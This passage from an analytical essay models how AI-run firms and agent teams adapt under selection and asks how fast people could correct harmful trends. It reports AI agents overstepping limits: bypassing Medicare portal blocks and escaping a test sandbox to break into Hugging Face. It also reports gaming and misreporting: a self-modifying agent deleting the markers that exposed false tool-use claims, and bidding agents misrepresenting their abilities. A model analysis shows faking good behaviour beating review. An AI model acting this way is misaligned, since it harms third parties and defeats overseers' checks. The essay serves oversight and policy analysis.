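| Pilgrim and colleagues, charges for tokens | Prompt of one agent | 25 | 2.5 | Accuracy from 37% to 10% |
| Pilgrim and colleagues, no selection | Prompt of one agent | 25 | 2.5 | Accuracy from 38% to 67%, not significant |
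| Vallinder and Hughes | Strategy of one agent | 10 | About 5 | Cooperation rose or fell, depending on the model |
| Qi and colleagues, company filings | Members of a team | 30 | Not comparable | Test score from 45% to 60% |
| Cao and colleagues, longest run | Whole team | Over 100 | None | 1.21 times expert speed |
| Cao and colleagues, second task | Whole team | 21 | None | From 2.2 to 4.06 times standard speed |

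### Three ways to adapt

The experiments differ in how much information the agent writing a new variant has. In Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment, Claude rewrote prompts without information about what the market rewarded. In *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026), which evolves programs that play competitive games, a model gets the current program's results against each opponent and rewrites all 500 to 1,700 lines of it. Cao's supervisor reviews the whole history of a project. All of these are directed variation, but information about past failures makes a useful change more likely.

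Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, calculate how much time directed variation could save. This is a separate model from the one in which they study humans and AI evolving together. It can be retold with firms. Suppose demand each year favours either cheap goods or luxury goods, and only firms that made the right kind can open copies. If demand favours cheap goods with probability p, a type of firm grows fastest in the long run when a fraction p of its members make cheap goods. A type that always made the same kind would die out the first time demand went the other way. When a fraction f makes cheap goods instead, the type's growth (measured as a logarithm) falls short of the best possible by:

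loss = p × ln(p ÷ f) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − f))

Now let p change permanently from 0.4 to 0.6. Most firms still follow the old proportion, and their loss is 0.081 per generation. One firm in 10,000 already follows the new one. Lo and Zhao compare three ways in which the population could adapt:

- Darwinian: no firm changes, and the population adapts only as the better type out-reproduces the rest.
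- Lamarckian: the other firms also learn, closing 10% of the gap to the best behaviour in each generation, and their copies inherit what they learned.
- Agent-directed: before learning, each firm also designs one or more variants of itself, an outside evaluator picks the best, and the firm continues from that one. Each variant closes a random share of the gap, up to half.

Lo and Zhao measure speed by how fast the loss shrinks in the long run. Because the loss grows roughly with the square of the gap, each rate contains a factor of 2:

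- Darwinian: 2 × 0.081 = 0.16
- Lamarckian: −2 × ln(1 − 0.1) = 0.21
- Agent-directed, one variant: 0.21 + 2 × 0.307 = 0.82, where 0.307 is the average gain from the variant

A rate of 0.16 means that the loss shrinks by about 15% per generation, and a rate of 0.82 means 56%. The first two rates are close, but the Darwinian population takes far longer because the better type is rare at the start. Lo and Zhao call this delay the seed penalty. It lasts roughly ln(10,000) ÷ 0.081, or 114 generations, and grows by 28 generations for every tenfold drop in the starting share. Learning removes the penalty because the other firms improve without being replaced by the better type.

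The table gives the average number of generations in 200,000 simulations.

| Loss remaining | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, one variant | Agent-directed, ten variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

For the loss to fall to 1%, the gap must fall to about a tenth, which takes ln(0.1) ÷ ln(0.9) = 21.9 rounds, or about 22.

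Each added variant helps less than the one before. Reaching 1% takes 6.2 generations with one variant, 4.1 with five and about 3.7 with twenty. Even an unlimited number could close only half the gap before learning, which leaves 45% of it after each generation, so the population would still need three generations. If each variant uses a twentieth of the resources that a generation of learning does, five variants use the fewest resources overall in this example.

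Learning by firms beats selection in the long run only if it closes more than about 7.8% of the gap per generation. If it closes only 1%, reaching 1% of the loss takes 223 generations, longer than selection alone would take.

Lo and Zhao chose these values for illustration and did not measure them. They also assumed that every variant is an improvement and that the evaluator always recognizes the best one. But Cao's supervisor pursued many dead ends, and Harris's programs could design successors worse than themselves. Real agents would therefore probably need more generations than their model suggests, though perhaps still far fewer than selection alone would need.

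### Adapting faster to the wrong target

Lo and Zhao then give the evaluator a wrong target. The firms move towards the behaviour the evaluator prefers exactly as fast as they would have moved towards the right target, and extra variants get them there sooner. They improve steadily by the evaluator's measure, but their real loss either stops shrinking once they reach the wrong target or grows.

Suppose the best proportion is still 0.6 but the evaluator aims for 0.5. After about six generations with one variant, the firms are close to 0.5 and the evaluator scores them as nearly perfect, but their real loss is still about 0.02, a quarter of what it was. Only selection can remove the remaining loss, and only if some firms have stayed at 0.6. Those firms still leave more copies, but their advantage is now just 0.02 per generation, so a type that starts at one in 10,000 needs about 460 generations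 to reach half the population.

Lo and Zhao give a real example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system whose agents modify their own code. Its researchers used special markers in the logs to detect when an agent falsely claimed to have used a tool. One descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers.

This is more likely when the evaluator shares the designer's mistakes. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of self-improving agent systems, notes that the same model often both proposes changes and judges them, so which changes are kept depends mostly on that model's own judgment.

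In Lo and Zhao's model, survival eventually corrects the evaluator because survival depends on the real environment. But in Pilgrim's market that charged for tokens, survival itself favoured agents that gave wrong answers using few tokens, and more rounds would have increased their advantage. Whether selection among AI-run firms would correct a bad internal measure depends on whether customers, courts or someone else makes the harm costly to the firm.

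### How much of the change comes from design?

Selection contributes little to adaptation when the variants are good. In the Lamarckian version of Lo and Zhao's example, the type that was right from the start grows from one firm in 10,000 to only about 1.5 in 10,000, because the others catch up before it can spread. Nearly all of the adaptation comes from firms that changed, and it appears in the transmission term of Price's equation.

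Even where selection clearly mattered, it supplied only a small part of the information. In most runs of the market that charged for tokens, selection picked one founder out of 20, which takes 4.3 bits, and later choices among that founder's descendants added some more. The rewriting model supplied the idea of a silent calculator and the wording that made an agent behave like one.

The number of generations is a poor guide to how much AI-run firms could change, because agents can change without being replaced. Pilgrim and colleagues cite an experiment by Ying and co-authors (2026) in which the same agents bid for contracts throughout and rewrote their own instructions after reflecting on the results. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts.

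Design can also lead to outcomes that nobody intended. Claude wrote varied prompts, and the cheap ones survived in the market, which left agents that get 90% of their answers wrong.

When one model designs many firms, its biases can matter as much as its goals. If thousands of owners had the same model rewrite their firms' instructions, a bias like the one that may have raised accuracy in the neutral condition would push all those firms in the same direction at once, whether or not it helped any of them survive.

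## How many rounds could pass before people respond?

If the model that writes instructions for thousands of AI-run firms has a harmful bias, the damage depends partly on how soon people notice and correct it. The response time, from the start of the harmful trend to an effective human correction, limits how far one trend can go unopposed. A second, longer period is the years in which people still have enough control over AI-run firms to correct anything, and it limits how much change can build up through one trend after another.

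### 89 days from a break-in to a shutdown

There are too few AI-run firms to show how quickly people would notice a trend among them, so the best evidence comes from individual incidents involving AI agents.

On 18 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine when the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, blocked its access to some information. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent got around the blocks. It read public and non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it saw patients' records.

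OpenAI discovered the break-in only because it searched billions of past agent runs for other incidents after its agents attacked another company in July. By 12 August its security team had documented the Medicare case, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the message went to an inbox that staff checked once a day. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

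The 89 days from break-in to shutdown divide as follows:

- OpenAI took up to 55 days to document the break-in. It learned of the incident in August, so it needed at least 44.
- It took another 29 days to tell the agency.
- The agency took five days, including a weekend, to confirm the flaw and shut down the portal.

The total is a day shorter if counted from 19 June, the date in Australia at the time. Either way, about 94% of the delay had passed before the agency could do anything. If OpenAI's agents had not attacked another company in July, the delay might have been much longer.

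That company was Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. According to its technical report, OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents by 20 July, nine days after the attack began. That was much faster than in the Medicare case, partly because Hugging Face noticed the attack, which it disclosed on 16 July. Services Australia learned of its break-in from OpenAI's email.

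But nine days is the shortest way to count. The agents had already used an internal software store called Artifactory to communicate with each other in unexpected ways in May, and in early July they compromised it and caused an outage. Counting from May, OpenAI took 50 to 80 days to recognize where the behaviour was leading.

Break-ins leave traces in computer logs that investigators can search. A gradual trend, such as a rising share of firms that overcharge their customers, may show up only in statistics, which can be slow. The Bureau of Labor Statistics takes three quarters to confirm a business closure, and agent teams with the nine-day cycle estimated earlier could complete 30 cycles in that time.

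### Laws take years

Services Australia could shut down its own portal without a new law. Stopping a practice that is both profitable and legal may require one.

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force more than three years later, in August 2024. Its first bans applied from February 2025. The main duties for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. December 2027 is more than six and a half years after the proposal, enough time for about 268 nine-day cycles.

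In Australia, the Medicare incident strengthened the government's case for introducing an AI safety law in 2027, according to Information Age. Even a bill introduced on 1 January would come 197 days after the break-in, and parliament would still have to pass it.

Governments can act faster where they already have the power, and owners can close their own firms at any time. But owners have little reason to close a firm that profits from harming other people, so they can't be relied on to correct that kind of trend.

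### How long could people still correct anything?

People could lose the ability to correct AI-run firms if they came to depend on the firms too much, or if the firms no longer needed people. Forecasts of how long AI will take to transform the economy give a rough idea of when this might happen, although forecasters use different start and end points for the transition.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, puts about a year between AI that outperforms the best human programmers and AI far better than people at every mental task. Kokotajlo and his co-authors have since revised their dates. In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson estimated about three years between AI that could do a fifth of the economy's mental work and AI that could do all of it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the largest economic effects to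 take decades, because organizations adopt new technology slowly.

None of these forecasts directly estimates when people would lose control. The calculations below use Davidson's figure of three years, which lies between the other two. A one-year transition would contain a third as many rounds, and a 20-year transition nearly seven times as many.

### Rounds available and rounds needed

The table shows how many complete cycles fit into 44 days and into three years. Forty-four days is the shortest time in which OpenAI could have learned of the Medicare break-in. The last three columns use the earlier spread formula to give the share that a type starting at 0.1% of units would reach with an advantage of 3% or 10% per round, or if it doubled each round relative to its rivals.

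| Time available | Cycle | Complete rounds | 3% advantage | 10% advantage | Doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 days | Daily | 44 | 0.4% | 6% | Over 99.9% |
| 44 days | Weekly | 6 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 6% |
| 44 days | Monthly | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 44 days | Quarterly | 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Three years | Daily | 1,095 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Three years | Weekly | 156 | 9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
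| Three years | Monthly | 36 | 0.3% | 3% | Over 99.9% |
| Three years | Quarterly | 12 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 80% |

Within 44 days, a type with a 10% advantage remains a small minority even if owners select every day. A rare type can take over in that time only with daily selection and a very large advantage, unless owners keep only the best tenth of their units and the type is always among them. It then needs three rounds, so weekly selection is fast enough.

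In three years, a strongly favoured type can spread under any of these cycles, but selection can rarely build something complicated without help from designers. Even if owners keep only the best tenth each round, selection needs at least 300 rounds to match a manager's thousand-bit change, and only a daily cycle fits that many into three years. The market experiments with AI agents ran for 25 rounds, which would fit into 44 days at one round a day or into three years at one a month.

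The middle estimates of cycle time give the following numbers of complete rounds:

| Unit | Estimated cycle | Rounds in 44 days | Rounds in 89 days | Rounds in three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent team | 9 days | 4 | 9 | 121 |
| Venture with its own product | 84 days | 0 | 1 | 13 |
| Separate company | 243 days | 0 | 0 | 4 |

People could therefore respond to a harmful trend among separate companies before selection had completed one round, but they could easily be too late to respond to one among agent teams. Suppose a harmful type makes up 1% of agent teams when it starts doing visible damage, and the ratio of harmful teams to other teams doubles every nine days. After nine days, the time OpenAI needed to trace the Hugging Face attack, the harmful type makes up 2% of teams. After 44 days it makes up 23%, and after 89 days about 90%.

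Correcting the trend also takes time. People can remove the harmful type in a day by closing every team of that type, but closing 90% of the teams might cripple the businesses that rely on them. If people only change what owners reward, so that the ratio of harmful teams to other teams halves every nine days, they need another 89 days to bring the harmful type back down to 1% of teams.

These calculations leave out harmful changes that a shared model writes into every team at once.

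### People and AI evolving together

Lo and Zhao model human and AI populations that affect each other's growth. They define an AI generation as one cycle of training and deployment, which takes three months to a year. A human generation takes 25 to 30 years, or 25 to 120 AI generations. A three-year transition would span 3 to 12 AI generations.

Each AI system in Lo and Zhao's model either uses some of its resources to provide a service to people, which they call aligned behaviour, or uses all of them to copy itself. Systems built on the same technology can all fail at once, and if people then restore the ones that have helped them, selection favours some alignment as a kind of insurance. Selection stops favouring alignment if people can't tell which systems have helped them, or if AI systems become good enough at restoring themselves.

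While people control which AI systems may copy themselves, they can make alignment more common than selection alone would. Lo and Zhao ask what happens after this control ends. Suppose that systems that help people make 5% fewer copies of themselves, and that people no longer favor them. Ignoring rare failures, the ratio of aligned to self-directed systems then shrinks by 5% each AI generation. After 50 AI generations, which equal one human generation in their example, the ratio is about 8% of its original value (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08).

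This decline would be hard to notice at first. If there are 99 aligned systems for every self-directed one when control ends, 88% of systems are still aligned after 50 AI generations, but only 37% are after 100. In the first three years, the ratio of aligned to self-directed systems would fall by between 14% and 46%, which would leave at least 98% of systems aligned. People who checked the population during that time might conclude that alignment was lasting without their help.

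Lo and Zhao found the same pattern when they simulated 101 types with different degrees of alignment. They ran 40 AI generations of selection under human control and then removed the control. In three versions with different costs and failure rates, average alignment stayed at 0.87 or higher throughout the first human generation, but selection was slowly moving it towards 0.48, 0.38 and 0.20. The lowest of these is below the one third that people would need in that version to avoid eventual decline.

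The median time to get close to these final levels ranged from 600 to 2,200 AI generations. If a generation takes three months, that is 150 to 550 years. Agent teams on a nine-day cycle would need 15 to 54 years, and teams on a daily cycle 1.6 to 6 years. However, Lo and Zhao's generations include training new models, which nobody can yet do every day.

Timing also matters in a version where people restore AI systems more effectively as the human population grows. Population growth then encourages alignment, which in turn helps the population grow. If AI expands too quickly, the population shrinks and alignment falls, each worsening the other. Lo and Zhao ran two simulations from the same starting point. In one, AI suffered five widespread failures in the first human generation, which gave the human population time to grow and alignment time to rise. In the other, AI suffered only one, and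 the human population eventually shrank towards zero. In 52% of 1,000 simulations from that starting point, alignment reached a safe level within ten human generations.

Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because nobody knows how often such failures occur or how well people can target their help. The individuals in their model are also equal amounts of computing power, not firms.

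### Do people still control how AI reproduces?

Lo and Zhao treat the end of human control as something that may happen. In 2026 researchers argued about how close it already is.

In April the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned about what they call evolvable AI, systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. In their abstract, which The Living Library reprints, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. They argue that cheating, parasitism and deception then evolve reliably, even in very simple systems.

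The philosopher Maarten Boudry and his coauthor Simon Friederich had already used a similar distinction in *The Selfish Machine?*, which compared AI development with the domestication of animals. Developers, customers and regulators want obedient and helpful systems, so selection need not produce selfish ones. They agreed that AI could become very dangerous if it "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

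Both sides therefore think control over reproduction is crucial, but they disagree about whether people are losing it. Müller and his coauthors cite, among other examples, the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents modify their own code. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose the coding tests that determine which of its agents produce descendants.

They also disagree about open-weight models, which anyone can download, copy and modify. Müller and his coauthors think this looks more like an ecosystem than a farm, because users, hobbyists and competitors all select for different things. Boudry thinks it is still breeding, but with many breeders, as when thousands of farmers each chose which dogs or crops to breed. He accepts that some people will breed AI to hold users' attention or to attack others, but he blames the harm on those people's intentions, as he blames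 tobacco companies for making cigarettes addictive.

Müller and his coauthors think the comparison with farm animals is flawed because breeders chose animals for traits such as milk yield, which don't affect how easily people can control them, whereas developers select AI for intelligence. Boudry answers that chess computors have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. But chess programs are a weak comparison for AI-run firms because they can only make moves on a board, while the firms can spend money, hire people and sign up for services. The agents in the Hugging Face incident got past security controls although nobody had selected them for escaping. However, they had not escaped human control over reproduction, which is the subject of Boudry's argument.

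Müller and his coauthors argue that control must be perfect, because imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they want AI reproduction to remain under centralized human control that is "absolute and complete". Boudry agrees that feral AI would be hard to eradicate, but he expects an arms race like the long one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which neither side has won.

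In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appealed to the precautionary principle, which holds that people should not wait for scientific certainty before preventing serious or irreversible damage. They also argued that training already produces deceptive AI systems, and that people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their outward behaviour, without understanding what happens inside.

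In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that the precautionary principle ignores the cost of giving up a technology's benefits. He points out that dog breeders also judged animals by their outward traits for millennia. He argues that language models don't deceive people for their own advantage, because their reproduction doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds, and that they only imitate deception they have read about. Even so, he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

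### Does selfishness need thousands of generations?

Boudry thinks that a drive for self-preservation or dominance must come from programming or "thousands of generations of blind selection". Elsewhere he refers to millions of rounds. At one round a day, a thousand rounds take 2.7 years. Fitting a million into three years would require a round every 95 seconds. If he is right, AI-run firms could evolve such drives during a transition of a few years only if their cycles were extremely short.

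Harmful behaviour may need far fewer rounds, because language models' training data already includes a great deal about fraud and manipulation, so these behaviours don't have to evolve from scratch. In the market experiments with AI agents, average behaviour changed dramatically in less than one generation. Boudry could reply that imitated deception is not a selfish drive and that people wrote the rules of those markets, but imitated fraud costs customers just as much money.

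His distinction between breeding and blind selection is also less reassuring for AI-run firms than for chatbots. Owners who copy their most profitable firms are breeders in his sense, but they may not know why those firms are profitable. The researchers who charged agents for tokens got wrong answers they hadn't asked for.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but hard to apply without measurements. They propose that regulators assess how well the system around a model can evolve, as well as what the model can do. For AI-run firms, regulators could measure how long a cycle takes, what fraction of units owners replace each round, and how many foundings a person approves.

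### A human signature for every founding

Requiring a person to approve every new unit would slow selection by adding the approval time to each cycle and by limiting the number of new units to what reviewers can handle.

The delay matters most for agent teams. If a review adds two weeks, their cycle lengthens from nine days to 23, and three years contain 47 rounds instead of 121. In the earlier example, the harmful type that doubled every cycle grew from 1% to 90% of agent teams in 89 days. With the review, it would reach 13% in that time. For a separate company, the same two weeks would lengthen the 243-day cycle by less than 6%. Companies already need some human involvement, such as a human director, whereas nobody outside the owner's business has to approve an agent team.

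The number of reviewers matters more as the population grows. In the earlier example of a million agent teams, replacing the worst tenth every nine days means starting about 11,100 new teams a day. If each review takes an hour, reviewing them all would take about 1,400 full-time reviewers. With only 100 reviewers, owners could start no more than 800 teams a day, and a generation would take 1,250 days instead of 90.

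*Robot Evolution*, a 2021 article on the ethics of robots that build their own offspring, proposes similar limits. Robots would reproduce only at a central site, where staff could test every new robot, limit daily production and stop it altogether. A registry for AI-run firms could do much the same by issuing each approved unit the credentials it needs to open a bank account or rent computing power.

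### What would weaken the signature?

The simplest way to weaken the rule is to approve designs instead of units. If one signature covers a thousand copies, the reviewers no longer limit how many units are founded, and owners can copy an approved design without delay. Owners could also apply for approval while a unit's test is still running, so that the review adds no time to the cycle.

Reviewers may also approve almost everything, especially if they see only a summary and a score that AI agents prepared. A reviewer who rejects one application in 100 supplies at most 0.014 bits of information per round, compared with 3.3 bits when an owner keeps the best tenth. The review still delays the copies, but it hardly affects which types spread. Reviewers who work for the owner may look only for risks to the owner's profits.

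A rule about founding also doesn't cover changes to existing units. Cao's supervisor reorganized its team of agents more than 100 times without founding a competing team. An owner could similarly replace an approved firm's instructions and agents until nothing the reviewer approved was left. To prevent this, the rule would have to require new approval for any large change, which would also slow useful improvements.

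Competition also makes the rule harder to maintain. If one owner doubles the number of agent teams every nine days, and another waits for reviews and doubles every 23 days, then after 90 days the first has 1,024 teams for each one it started with, and the second has about 15. Unless someone enforces the rule, the owners who ignore it will soon run most of the teams.

In another part of Lo and Zhao's model, harsh enforcement can backfire too. People restrict copying by systems they judge to be self-directed, but they misjudge one system in ten. A system loses 10% of its copies by behaving well, 15% by faking good behaviour and 20% by copying itself outside human control. The table gives each type's number of copies relative to a self-directed system that nobody penalizes.

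| Copies that a system loses if judged self-directed | Openly self-directed | Well-behaved | Faking good behaviour | Outside human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.91** | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | **0.87** | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | **0.85** | 0.80 |

Good behaviour wins only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. If the penalty is lower, ignoring the rules works better. If it is higher, faking works better, because in this model faking always succeeds, while a system that behaves well still risks a severe penalty by mistake. Halving the reviewers' error rate from 10% to 5% would raise the upper limit above 100%, so good behaviour would win even under a complete ban on copying by systems that fail the review.

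Reviewers can keep their error rate low only if they still understand the work they are judging. Lo and Zhao also model people who choose between maintaining their own skills, which lowers their normal success, and relying on AI. In an example where the reduction is 30%, people keep enough skill to control AI only if a serious AI failure is likely enough within a human generation. If the risk of failure is 1% per AI generation, 13 AI generations per human generation are enough. If the risk is 0.2%, it takes 64, because more reliable AI gives people less reason to stay in practice.
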